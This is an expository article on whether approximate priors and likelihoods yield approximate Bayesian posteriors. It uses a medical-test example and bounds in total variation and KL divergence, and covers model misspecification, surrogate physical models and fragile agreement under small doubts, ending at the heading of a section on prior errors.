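# Do approximate priors and likelihoods give approximate posteriors? The robustness of Bayesian inference to wrong models

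## What it means for a posterior to be approximately right

Bayesian inference uses Bayes' theorem to revise the probabilities of hypotheses when new data arrive. The theorem combines a prior, which is the probability distribution over the hypotheses before accounting for the data, with a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis. The result is the posterior, a new distribution over the same hypotheses.

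The priors and likelihoods used in Bayes' theorem are almost always approximate, though the theorem itself is exact. People estimate priors, borrow them or pick them for convenience, and likelihoods come from simplified models or from fitted functions such as neural networks. Whether a small error in these inputs causes only a small error in the posterior depends on the kind of error, and for some kinds the posterior can be badly wrong.

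### Bayes' theorem and its parts

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test for it comes back positive for 90% of the sick (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of the healthy (its false-positive rate). When a patient tests positive, the two hypotheses, sick and healthy, have prior probabilities 0.01 and 0.99 and likelihoods 0.9 and 0.001. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.009 for sick and 0.00099 for healthy. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.00999, gives posterior probabilities that add up to 1. The sum is called the evidence, Z. It is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which here is the chance that a patient picked at random tests positive. The posterior probability of disease is 0.009/0.00999, or about 90%.

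The same calculation works with numbers of patients instead of probabilities. Of 100,000 patients, 1,000 are sick, and 900 of those test positive. Of the 99,000 healthy patients, 99 test positive. So 900 of the 999 patients who test positive are sick.

If the false-positive rate is 1.1% instead of 0.1%, the healthy positives rise from 99 to 1,089 and the posterior falls from 90.1% to 900/1,989, or 45%. An error of one percentage point has halved the posterior. An error of the same size in the sensitivity, 91% instead of 90%, raises the posterior only to 90.2%.

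A one-point error in the false-positive rate changes the posterior more than a one-point error in the sensitivity because updating depends on ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating as rescaling, which leaves the ratio between two possibilities' probabilities unchanged if the data fit both equally well. If the data fit one better, updating multiplies that ratio by the ratio of their likelihoods. The patient starts with odds of 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.001 = 900, so the posterior odds are about 9.1 to 1. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.1% multiplies that rate by eleven, which divides the posterior odds by eleven. Raising the sensitivity by one percentage point raises both the sensitivity and the posterior odds by only about 1%.

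Often the hypotheses are the possible values of a number, θ, and there are infinitely many of them. The prior is then a density π(θ), a curve whose area over any range is the probability of that range, and the sum becomes an integral:

$$\pi(\theta \mid y) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(y;\theta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \pi(\theta)\,p(y;\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here y is the data and p(y;θ) is the likelihood, and θ can be the false-positive rate. Suppose a laboratory starts with a flat prior between 0 and 1, tests 1,000 healthy people and gets one positive. The likelihood is 1000·θ(1−θ)⁹⁹⁹, Z is 1/1001, and the posterior density peaks at 0.1% with a mean of about 0.2%. The posterior probability of a rate above 1.1% is about two in ten thousand, so testing these 1,000 people would have been enough to catch the error that halved the patient's posterior.

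### Close to what?

The ideal posterior is the one that the exact prior and likelihood would give. The working posterior is the one we compute from the same data with the prior and likelihood we actually use. "Approximately right" can mean three things, and a working posterior may be approximately right in one sense but not in another.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, considers an analysis meaningful only if the working posterior is close to the ideal posterior, because analysts use "functioning" priors and likelihoods in place of the ones they would ideally use. A likelihood that looks right may still fail. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2023), in *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference*, compared a normal distribution with a Student's t distribution, a similar bell curve with heavier tails. The two are almost indistinguishable when plotted, but they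 gave very different predictions after being updated on 1,000 observations, nine-tenths of them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the rest from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 3. The fitted normal curve matches the mean and variance of all the data, including the outliers, so it has a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2, which describes neither group.

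A posterior can be approximately right in the sense of being close to the truth about the world. Even the ideal posterior can mislead in a single case, since one in ten of the patients it gives a 90% probability of disease is healthy. More data usually help if some value of θ is true. If none is, the posterior moves toward the best available approximation to the distribution of the data, which may give poor values for the quantities a scientist cares about, as Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) shows that someone who thinks the model might be wrong stays uncertain about θ even if they know the data distribution perfectly.

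A posterior from a wrong model can support some predictions and decisions well and others badly. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, imagine a statistician who fits a normal distribution to data that really follow an exponential distribution, which has no negative values and a long right tail. The mistake hardly affects an estimate of the mean from a large sample, but it can greatly affect the probability assigned to an interval. If the true mean is 1, the exponential distribution puts 39% of its probability between 0 and 0.5. The normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts 15% there, and another 16% on impossible negative values.

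A wrong posterior can also lead to the right decision. A doctor who treats every patient whose posterior probability is above 30% will make the same choice at 45% as at 90%, but the difference would matter to a surgeon who operates only above 60%. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter gives an example from the RECOVERY trials of COVID-19 treatments. The standard analysis of the steroid dexamethasone falsely assumed that all patients in a group had the same chance of survival. But the drug's effect was so strong that a more realistic model would have made little difference, and the finding changed clinical practice.

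### Is there an exact prior?

An ideal posterior exists only if an exact prior does. One candidate for that prior is the full set of beliefs a careful reasoner would hold given unlimited time. Bayesians disagree about how far reason determines those beliefs. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, whereas objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which roughly means spreading probability evenly unless there is a reason not to. On either view, the beliefs are hard to write down exactly. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) hold that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, but that no amount of questioning recovers an expert's probabilities perfectly. In a passage quoted by Watson and Holmes, Leonard Savage, a founder of the subjective theory, conceded that "an aura of vagueness" surrounds many personal probabilities.

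The other candidate for the correct prior is a real frequency. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses the distribution that actually generated the parameter. In this sense, the 1% in the medical example is exact if the patient is a random draw from a population in which 1% are sick. But every patient belongs to many populations. If a specialist referred this patient, and 5% of that specialist's referrals have the disease, the posterior at the higher false-positive rate rises from 45% to 81%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, observes that the right class seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, and that it is unclear what counts as relevant without already using probabilities.

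A physical constant has one fixed value, with no population of values behind it. The correct prior in the frequency sense is then a spike at the true value, and every spread-out prior is wrong. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* discusses the False Confidence Theorem, according to which there are always some false hypotheses in this situation to which the posterior frequently gives high probability. The frequency standard is severe, since choosing a prior that meets it requires already knowing the true value.

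Some deny that there is a true probability for a posterior to approximate. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in a 1974 preface, reprinted in *Probability Does Not Exist Part III*. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, stresses that de Finetti rejected probability as an objective property of the world but kept it as degree of belief. Spiegelhalter allows something close to an objective probability for dice, lotteries, gas molecules and genetic inheritance, but says that elsewhere there is usually no true number to estimate. Andrew Gelman replies in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025) that straight lines do not exist either, and that both belong to mathematical models, which people use to make predictions and then correct against reality.

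Gelman and Shalizi apply this view to the prior. They note that most statisticians do not believe their own models, so a prior that gives the model's parameter values a total probability of 1 cannot represent their beliefs. They treat it as a testable assumption, used partly to keep estimates from fitting noise. But Gelman and Christian Hennig, in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), say that if the prior is a purely technical device, the posterior distribution has no proper interpretation, and only summaries with known error rates, such as its mean, should be interpreted.

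The dispute matters less to someone using a posterior than it might seem. Even if there is no exact prior, a reasonable person could have used any of a range of priors, and it still matters whether the conclusion changes across that range. The quality of predictions and decisions does not depend on the dispute.

### Measuring the error

Comparing two distributions takes a measure of distance. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review ten of them, and two matter most here. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1 and has a practical meaning: if a cost lies between 0 and 10,000 dollars, two posteriors at a distance of 0.45 can disagree about the expected cost by at most 4,500 dollars. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the average log-ratio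 of p to q, taken under p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is not symmetric, so swapping p and q changes the number, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that p allows.

Errors in the prior and likelihood functions can be absolute or relative. Absolute error is the difference between the approximate and exact values. Relative error is their ratio, or equivalently the difference of their logarithms. The table applies all of these to the medical test, with an exact false-positive rate of 0.1% and an approximate rate of 1.1%.

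| | Test result of a healthy patient | Diagnosis after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and working probability | 0.1% and 1.1% positive | 90.1% and 45.2% sick |
| Absolute error | 0.010 | 0.45 |
| Total variation distance | 0.010 | 0.45 |
| KL divergence, averaged under the exact distribution | 0.0077 | 0.45 |
| KL divergence, averaged under the working distribution | 0.016 | 0.62 |
| Relative error | rate 11 times too high | odds 11 times too low |

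Only the relative error stays the same size from input to posterior, because Bayes' theorem divides by Z, the probability of the test result. A positive result is rare, with Z about 0.01, so an absolute error of 0.01 is as large as Z itself. After a negative result, Z is about 0.99 and the same error has almost no effect, so the probability of disease is 0.1% with or without it. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves general bounds of this type, in which the posterior error is at most the input error times a constant that depends on Z.

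Whether approximate inputs give an approximate posterior depends on how we measure "approximate". Two measures can disagree about which of two posteriors is closer to the ideal. A working false-positive rate of exactly zero gives a posterior of 100%, which in total variation is much nearer to the ideal 90% than 45% is, yet its KL divergence is infinite because it rules out a healthy patient. Similarly, *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) finds that the same posteriors can be unstable under arbitrarily small total variation changes to the prior but stable, with enough data, under small KL changes. According to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013), Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite but may be brittle for continuous quantities, meaning that tiny changes to the model can produce almost any conclusion. It is also easy to choose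 a measure by accident when choosing a training target for a machine-learning model. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) uses such distances both as training targets and to judge how stable a posterior is, but a model trained to be close in one sense may be far off in the sense that matters for the posterior.

### When no setting of the model is true

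These distances can compare a working posterior with an ideal one within the same model. But the model itself can also be wrong. Jewson calls a model correctly specified if some parameter value gives the distribution that produced the data, and misspecified otherwise.

Suppose a clinic repeats the test on the patient and treats the two results as independent, with a false-positive rate of θ each time. But the false positives actually come from a harmless antibody, so the test gives each person the same result every time. Among healthy people, 1.1% test positive twice and the rest never do. No θ reproduces this, because independent errors would give mixed results to a fraction 2θ(1−θ) of healthy people, which is zero only if θ is 0 or 1. With θ at 1.1%, the correct rate for a single test, a second positive raises the working posterior from 45% to over 98%. The right answer is still 45%, because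 the second test carried no information. A third positive would increase the error. More data generally reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not correct a wrong model.

Anyone who has to rely on a working posterior can therefore start by bounding the errors in the prior and the likelihood, in relative terms where possible, since the bound may show that they are too small to matter. The bound limits only how far the working posterior is from the ideal one, so the next step is to ask whether the model could be true for any setting of its parameters. The last step is to check the posterior against data and against cases with known answers, and to repair the model or the update rule if the posterior fails.

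Checking has to cover the computation as well. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner (2021), in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night*, point out that most posteriors are too hard to calculate exactly, and that the usual approximations add their own errors, sometimes by understating the uncertainty. They recommend specifying the model, computing the posterior, checking the computation, checking the model, then revising the model and repeating the process. A known hazard is that a model revised to fit the data will look good when tested on the same data.

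## Bounding the effect of an error in the likelihood

Suppose the prior π(θ) is exact and only the likelihood is approximate. Write L(θ) for the exact likelihood of the observed data and L̃(θ) for the approximate one. The ideal posterior is proportional to π(θ)L(θ) and the working posterior to π(θ)L̃(θ). (An error in the prior enters the same product, but it does not build up with the data in the same way.) A limit on the ratio of the two likelihoods gives a strong guarantee on how far the posterior can move, a limit on their difference gives a weak one, and a limit on the average error gives one in between.

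### When the ratio is close to 1 everywhere

Suppose the log of the approximate likelihood L̃ is within ε of the exact log-likelihood at every θ. Then L̃ is too large or too small by a factor of at most e^ε. In the worst case, it is too large by e^ε at one value of θ and too small by e^ε at another, so the posterior odds between them change by a factor of e^(2ε). The same limit holds for the odds of any event against its complement, because summing over many values of θ cannot change the odds by a larger factor than the worst single pair does.

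To turn this into a total variation distance, take the logarithm of the odds. The log-odds of any event can shift by at most 2ε. A shift of a given size changes a probability most when it straddles even odds, so the worst case runs from log-odds of −ε to log-odds of +ε:

$$\mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} \;=\; \tanh\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)$$

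For small errors this is about ε/2.

| Largest error in the log-likelihood (ε) | Largest factor on posterior odds | Largest total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 490 million | 0.9999 |

The guarantee on odds also covers rare events. If ε is 0.1, an event with an ideal posterior probability of one in a million has a working probability between about 0.8 and 1.2 in a million. Knowing only that the total variation distance is 0.05 would allow a working probability as high as 5%.

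A constant factor in the likelihood has no effect at all. If L̃ is 1,000 times too small at every θ, then so is the evidence Z, and the division cancels the error. The converse also holds: as Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, prove, two likelihoods give the same posterior from the same prior only if their logarithms differ by a constant wherever the prior puts probability. So ε can be half the gap between the largest and smallest log errors, which may be much less than the largest error itself. (The constant does matter to someone who compares two models by their values of Z.)

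In the medical example, the false-positive rate was eleven times too high. The gap between the log errors is therefore log 11, or 2.4, so ε is 1.2 and the distance can be at most 0.54. The actual distance was 0.45, not far below the bound.

The bound requires the error in the log-likelihood to be at most ε for every θ, which can fail even when the posteriors are close. Suppose we measure θ once with normal noise, use a flat prior, and assume a noise standard deviation of 1.01 when the true one is 1. The error in the log-likelihood grows with the square of the distance between θ and the measurement, so no finite ε bounds it for all θ. Yet the two posteriors are only about 0.005 apart in total variation, because the large errors occur where both posteriors have very little probability.

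### When only the plain difference is small

Now suppose that L̃ is within η of L at every θ, as an absolute error. Total variation distance equals half the area between the two posterior densities. Adding and subtracting πL̃/Z inside that area splits it into two parts, one for the error in the likelihood and one for the resulting error in the evidence, where Z̃ is the evidence computed from L̃:

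$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\int \pi\left|\frac{L}{Z}-\frac{\tilde L}{\tilde Z}\right|d\theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{2Z}\int \pi\,|L-\tilde L|\,d\theta+\frac{|Z-\tilde Z|}{2Z} \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{Z}$$

Each part is at most η/(2Z), because an average over the prior cannot exceed the largest error. The bound is useful only if η is well below Z, and Z is often tiny.

Suppose we flip a coin 20 times and observe a particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails. If θ is the chance of heads, the likelihood is θ¹⁴(1−θ)⁶. Under a uniform prior, Z is 1/813,960, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Even an error of η = 0.001 makes η/Z about 814. The distance can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

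The bound is not merely pessimistic here, because a likelihood within 0.001 of the exact one can give a very different posterior. The exact likelihood peaks at 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, so any function that stays between 0 and 0.001 is within 0.001 of it. One such function is the mirror-image likelihood θ⁶(1−θ)¹⁴, for 6 heads and 14 tails, which differs from the exact likelihood by less than 5 × 10⁻⁶ everywhere. The resulting posterior gives a 4% probability that the coin favours heads, whereas the ideal posterior gives 96%.

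Recording the same data differently can rescale the likelihood without changing the posterior. If we record only that 14 of the 20 flips were heads, and not their order, the likelihood is 38,760 times larger at every θ and Z is 1/21. An error of 0.001 in this likelihood can move the posterior by at most 0.021 in total variation distance. Rescaling doesn't change the relative error, and keeping that within 2% at every θ is enough to hold the distance to about 0.01.

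### Errors that are small on average

A fitted or simplified likelihood is often good over most of the parameter range and poor in a few places, so neither ε nor η is small everywhere. Björn Sprungk deals with this case in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*. First scale the exact likelihood so that its peak is 1, and suppose the approximate one never exceeds 1. Then

$$\mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \frac{1}{Z}\int \pi(\theta)\,\bigl|\log \tilde L(\theta)-\log L(\theta)\bigr|\,d\theta$$

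The distance is at most the log-likelihood error, averaged over the prior and divided by Z. The proof resembles the one for η/Z. For two numbers between 0 and 1, the absolute difference is at most the absolute difference of their logarithms, so the averaged log error can replace the averaged absolute error. If the approximate likelihood rises above 1, the bound must be multiplied by its peak value.

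If the likelihood is scaled so that its peak is 1, Z is 0.25 in the 20-flip example, so an average log error of 0.01 moves the posterior by at most 0.04. But Z falls as data accumulate, because the likelihood narrows and covers less of the prior. Z is 0.036 for 700 heads in 1,000 flips. For ten separate coins, each with 700 heads in 1,000 flips, it is 0.036¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and no realistic average error would be small enough for the bound to be useful.

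The effect is real, though usually smaller than the bound suggests. Suppose an approximate log-likelihood is exact except between θ = 0.70 and θ = 0.73, where it is too low by 1. Averaged over a uniform prior, the error is 0.03. After 14 heads in 20 flips, only 12% of the ideal posterior lies in that range, so the error moves the posterior by 0.07. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, 48% of the ideal posterior lies there but only 25% of the working posterior does, so the error moves the posterior by 0.23. More generally, Sprungk shows by construction that one can always find a likelihood with an arbitrarily small average error whose peak is in the wrong place, and that with enough data the working posterior settles on the wrong peak.

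Bounds that use other measures of distance also divide by the evidence Z. *Bayesian Posterior Perturbation Analysis with Integral Probability Metrics* (Garbuno-Iñigo, Helin and colleagues, 2023) measures the distance between two posteriors by the largest difference in the average value of any function from a chosen class. Someone who cares about one quantity, such as the peak temperature in an engine, only needs a class that contains it. The bound covers log-likelihoods that grow without limit, but it still divides by the evidence of each posterior. *Deep surrogate accelerated delayed-acceptance HMC for Bayesian inference of spatio-temporal heat fluxes* (2022) derives a similar bound for heat flow in rotating discs, and warns that a poor prior makes approximation harder by making Z small.

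These are all upper limits, so they leave open whether the posterior must become more sensitive as Z falls. Cvetković and Lie add lower limits. For likelihoods that never exceed 1 and never come arbitrarily close to 0, they show that

$$\frac12\min\!\left(\frac{L_{\min}}{Z},\frac{\tilde L_{\min}}{\tilde Z}\right)D \;\le\; \mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \frac{D}{2\min(Z,\tilde Z)}, \qquad D=\int \pi\left|\log\frac{\tilde L}{L}-\log\frac{\tilde Z}{Z}\right|d\theta$$

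Here L_min is the lowest value of the likelihood, and D is the average log error after subtracting the harmless constant. Because Z is in the denominator on both sides, they conclude that sensitivity will in general increase as Z falls. Sprungk had shown only that it could increase.

The lower limit is weaker than this conclusion implies. Z is an average of the likelihood, so it can never be below the lowest value, and the factor in front of D can never exceed ½. The factor does rise if Z falls while the lowest likelihood stays the same. But more data usually reduce the lowest likelihood much faster than Z, and for the coin the lowest likelihood is zero from the start, which leaves no lower limit. In the medical example D is 1.7 and the two limits are 0.085 and 85, with the actual distance of 0.45 in between. The result does establish that an error of this kind always changes the posterior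 unless the error is constant.

A sharper account of sensitivity comes from averaging over the ideal posterior instead of the prior. Let δ(θ) be the error in the log-likelihood, log L̃ − log L. Writing out the KL divergence of the ideal posterior from the working one gives an exact formula, in which E and Var are the mean and variance under the ideal posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \log E\!\left[e^{\delta}\right]-E[\delta] \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta)\quad\text{for small }\delta$$

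Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the distance is at most about half the standard deviation of δ across the ideal posterior. Constant errors don't affect this bound, and neither do large errors at parameter values the posterior rules out. In the example where the log-likelihood is too low by 1 between 0.70 and 0.73, the bound is 0.16 for 20 flips and 0.25 for 1,000, while the posterior actually moves by 0.07 and 0.23.

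The formula also implies that an approximate likelihood needs to be accurate where the ideal posterior is concentrated. Since nobody knows that region in advance, the heat-flow study uses the best available approximation to the posterior to decide where accuracy matters.

### Averaging over the data

The bounds so far concern one data set, the one in hand. A different kind of guarantee covers all the data sets that might have arisen. The prior and likelihood together define a joint distribution over parameters and data: draw θ from the prior, then draw y from the likelihood. Let p be the exact joint distribution and q the approximate one. The KL divergence of a joint distribution splits into a part for the data and a part for the parameter given the data:

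$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\theta,y)\,\|\,q(\theta,y)\bigr)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\bigr)+E_{y\sim p}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\theta\mid y)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Neither part can be negative, so the KL error of the posterior, averaged over data drawn from the exact joint distribution, is at most the KL error of the joint distribution. This bound does not involve dividing by Z, because a data set with a small Z is also rare and gets little weight in the average.

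Total variation has a similar bound with an extra factor of 2. The average posterior error is the distance between p(y)p(θ|y) and p(y)q(θ|y). By the triangle inequality, it is at most the distance between the joint distributions p(y)p(θ|y) and q(y)q(θ|y) plus the distance between q(y)q(θ|y) and p(y)q(θ|y). The second distance equals the distance between the two distributions of the data, which is never larger than the first, so the average posterior error is at most twice the distance between the joint distributions.

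In the medical example, the joint KL divergence between the exact and approximate models is 0.0076. Of this, 0.0031 comes from predicting the wrong share of positive tests, and 0.0045 is the average error in the diagnosis. Almost all of the diagnostic error comes from the 1% of patients who test positive, whose individual KL error is 0.45. The average is small because most people test negative, so it can hide a large error for patients who test positive.

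The average error limits how many patients can have such a large error. The total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.0099, so the average posterior error is at most 0.0198. If a share s of patients had an error of 0.44 or more, the average would be at least 0.44s, so s is at most 4.5%, compared with an actual share of 1%.

All this assumes that the data come from the exact joint distribution. That is true of simulated data, so the bound is useful for judging a neural network trained on simulations. For real data, it is true only if the exact prior and likelihood describe the world correctly.

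### How errors add up over many observations

For independent observations, the likelihood is a product of one factor per observation, so the log-likelihood is a sum and its errors add. Suppose each factor is within 1% of the right value, a log error of up to about 0.01. After 1,000 observations, the total error can reach 10 for each hypothesis, so the log-odds between two hypotheses can shift by 20, which changes the odds by a factor of 490 million. This happens if the error is systematic, with each observation's log-likelihood 0.01 too high for one hypothesis and 0.01 too low for the other.

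If the errors instead have signs that vary at random from one observation to the next, most of them cancel. Their total then grows like the square root of n, so the log-odds typically shift by 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.63. That changes the odds by a factor of about 1.9.

The harm done by a shift of 20 depends on the strength of the evidence. If each observation favours the true hypothesis by 0.1 on average, the ideal log-odds after 1,000 observations are near 100, and a shift to 80 or 120 would not change the conclusion. If each favours it by only 0.01, the ideal log-odds are near 10, and a shift of 20 in the wrong direction makes them −10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 for the false hypothesis. More data make this worse. After 10,000 observations the shift would be 200, so the ideal log-odds would be 100 and the working log-odds −100.

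On a continuous scale there are always neighbouring values of θ that the data barely separate, so even a small systematic error eventually matters. Suppose a thermometer reads 0.01 degrees too high and nobody knows. The noise in each reading is normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the prior for the temperature is flat.

| Readings | Standard deviation of the posterior | Total variation distance from the ideal posterior | How often a 95% interval contains the true temperature | Largest bias that keeps the distance to 0.04 |
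|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 95% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 83% | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | almost 1 | almost never | 0.0001 |

With a million readings, the estimate is still off by only about a hundredth of a degree, which may be good enough. But the stated uncertainty is too small, at a tenth of the error.

*On asymptotic validity of naive inference with an approximate likelihood* (Ogden, 2016) gives a general rule for how accurate a likelihood must be. The rule limits the error in the slope of the log-likelihood, meaning its rate of change with θ, because a slope error moves the peak, whereas a constant error does no harm. With n observations, the peak moves by roughly the total slope error divided by n, while the posterior's width shrinks like 1/√n. The shift is therefore small compared with the width if the total slope error grows more slowly than √n. Ogden proves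 that the total variation distance between the exact and approximate posteriors then goes to zero, provided that the slope error over the whole parameter range and the curvature error near the truth both grow more slowly than n.

Earlier work required the total error in the log-likelihood to vanish, which is much stricter. Under Ogden's conditions, the posterior can still converge on the ideal one even if that error grows rapidly with n. If the slope error grows faster than √n but slower than n, estimates still converge on the true value, but the intervals around them contain it less often than they should.

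To keep the total variation distance within 0.05 in the worst case, the whole log-likelihood must be accurate to within 0.1, so with 1,000 observations the log of each observation's factor must be accurate to within 0.0001. If the errors vary at random in sign, errors of about 0.003 each are usually small enough. In either case, a likelihood that is accurate enough for one data set may not be accurate enough for a larger one.

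Ogden tests the rule on a model with n items and m yes-or-no observations of each. Every item has its own success rate, and the unknown θ measures how much these rates vary. The exact likelihood needs an integral for each item, and the Laplace approximation replaces the function inside each integral with a bell curve. The slope error for one item shrinks like 1/m², but there are n items, so the total is of order n/m². This total grows more slowly than √n only if m grows faster than the fourth root of n.

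Ogden simulated 10,000 data sets at each of several sizes, from 1,000 to 10,000 items. When m grew like n to the power 0.3, the working posterior approached the exact one. When m grew like n to the power 0.2, the two moved apart as data accumulated, although the approximation to each item's integral became more accurate. The second result refuted the conjecture that any growth in m would be enough, made by Rue and colleagues (2009), whose widely used method relies on the Laplace approximation.

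### Dependent data treated as independent

If an analyst treats dependent observations as independent, the likelihood can be exactly right for each observation and still be wrong for all of them together. The repeated medical test is an extreme case.

Much weaker dependence can also distort the posterior. Take 1,000 readings of a quantity, each with the correct mean and the correct noise, and suppose every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.01. The readings share a small common error, which averaging does not remove. The variance of their mean is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, times what the independence assumption implies. The 1,000 readings are therefore as informative as about 91 independent ones, and adding more readings could never raise that number above 100. The working posterior is 3.3 times too narrow, so its 95% interval contains the true value only about 45% of the time.

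Checking the readings one at a time would not reveal this error. Nor does the error average out, because each reading adds too much support for whatever value the shared error favours.

Ignoring part of the dependence is sometimes safe. Ogden's other example is the Ising model, a square grid of variables that are each +1 or −1 and tend to match their neighbours. With m variables on each side, the computing time for the exact likelihood grows exponentially with m. A faster approximation keeps the dependence only within strips of k neighbouring rows. When the dependence between neighbours is weak, the slope error falls exponentially as k increases, so strips whose width grows like the logarithm of m are enough, and the computing time grows only like a power of m.

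### Approximate physical models

In much of science and engineering, the likelihood contains a physical model. The model predicts instrument readings from an unknown, such as the initial state of a fluid, and the likelihood compares those predictions with the actual readings. Solving the model's equations exactly is often too slow, so people use a faster approximation, called a surrogate.

If a surrogate's predictions are off by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation in each of 1,000 readings, the log-likelihood of the true value is too low by 5 on average. This is because the squared prediction errors, with each error measured in standard deviations of the noise, add to the expected mismatch with the data at the true value, as *Mitigating surrogate model error in inverse problems via generalised Bayesian inference* (2026) explains. The paper proposes rescaling the log-likelihood to return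 the expected mismatch to its proper level.

Seizilles and Siebel (2026), in *Posterior Contraction under Misspecification and Heteroscedasticity in Non-linear Inverse Problems*, study how fast a surrogate must improve as readings accumulate. Suppose that after N readings the exact posterior puts nearly all its probability within a distance δ_N of the truth, measured in terms of predicted readings, and that δ_N shrinks as N grows. The posterior from the surrogate then contracts toward the truth at the same rate if the surrogate's error is at most a small constant times δ_N².

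The square arises because a candidate whose predictions are off by δ_N loses about Nδ_N² units of log-likelihood relative to the truth. Over N readings, a surrogate error of order δ_N² can add up to about the same amount and cancel that loss. The error must be a small fraction of δ_N² to guarantee that this doesn't happen.

In one of their examples, the unknown is the initial velocity of a two-dimensional fluid that follows the Navier–Stokes equations, and the viscosity and outside force are known only approximately. How fast δ_N² shrinks depends on how smooth the initial velocity is under the prior. For a smoothness of 6 on their scale, it shrinks like N to the power −6/7, so a hundred times as many readings require the viscosity and force to be about 50 times more accurate, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. In another example, the inaccuracy comes from a solver that improves its answer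 in repeated steps. By the same condition, the solver can stop once two successive answers differ by less than δ_N² divided by log N, up to a constant.

If the surrogate cannot improve that fast, the posterior still contracts, but the distance shrinks only at the rate of log N times the square root of the surrogate's error. The relative error in the assumed noise level must shrink as fast as δ_N² if that level may be too low, but only has to tend to zero if it is always too high. Overstating the noise is safer because it makes each reading count for less.

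These theorems show that the working posterior will contract around the true value, but not that it will match the ideal posterior. It could still give an interval that is too narrow, as the thermometer's posterior does with 10,000 readings.

### Small doubts about the likelihood

So far the analyst has treated a wrong likelihood as known. A more careful analyst might admit some doubt about the likelihood and try to learn it from the data. According to Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, even a tiny doubt about the likelihood can stop two people from agreeing, however much evidence they share.

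Their main example has two possible states of the world, A and B, and two people who see the same stream of signals, a and b. Signal a is more common in state A and signal b in state B. If both people know exactly how reliable the signals are, they both learn the state, whatever priors they started from. In the example, however, each is only almost sure of the reliability. Each puts nearly all the probability on a narrow range of values, and the rest on the possibility that the reliability could be anything, in which case the signals give no information about the state. The two people's narrow ranges are very close together but do not overlap.

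Suppose the first person's range is one percentage point wide and centred on 70%, the second's is equally wide and centred on 72%, and each gives the alternative a probability of one in a thousand. Their prior probabilities for A are 1/3 and 2/3. Signal a turns up 70% of the time. After 1,000 signals, a frequency of 70% is compatible with both ranges, and both people are more than 99.9% sure of A. After 100,000 signals, the first person is even more sure, but the second can now tell 70% from 72%, concludes that the signals are uninformative, and returns to a probability of 2/3 for A.

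They end a third apart. If the ranges become narrower, the centres move closer together and the doubt shrinks towards zero, the gap takes longer to appear but does not close. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. However small the doubt and however close the beliefs come to the standard model, agreement always lasts through a long middle period, but for every standard model there is some form of vanishing doubt under which agreement then fails. The two people still agree about how often signal a will appear in future and disagree only about what it means.

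The ratio bound explains why this is possible. In the long run, a person's posterior depends on the ratio between the densities they give to the observed frequency under A and under B. Two people can both put nearly all their probability close to 70% and still have very different ratios at the frequency that occurs. The first thousand signals don't measure the frequency precisely enough to reveal this difference, but the next hundred thousand do.

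The theorem shows only that some small doubts destroy agreement, so it is less clear how often this happens in practice. When the ratios converge smoothly as the doubt shrinks, the outcome depends on the tails, meaning how quickly a person's probability falls with distance from the expected frequency. In the paper's leading case, agreement is fragile if the tails fall slowly, like a power of the distance, and survives if they fall exponentially, like a normal distribution's, but few people could say which kind describes their own doubts.

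## Bounding the effect of an error in the prior

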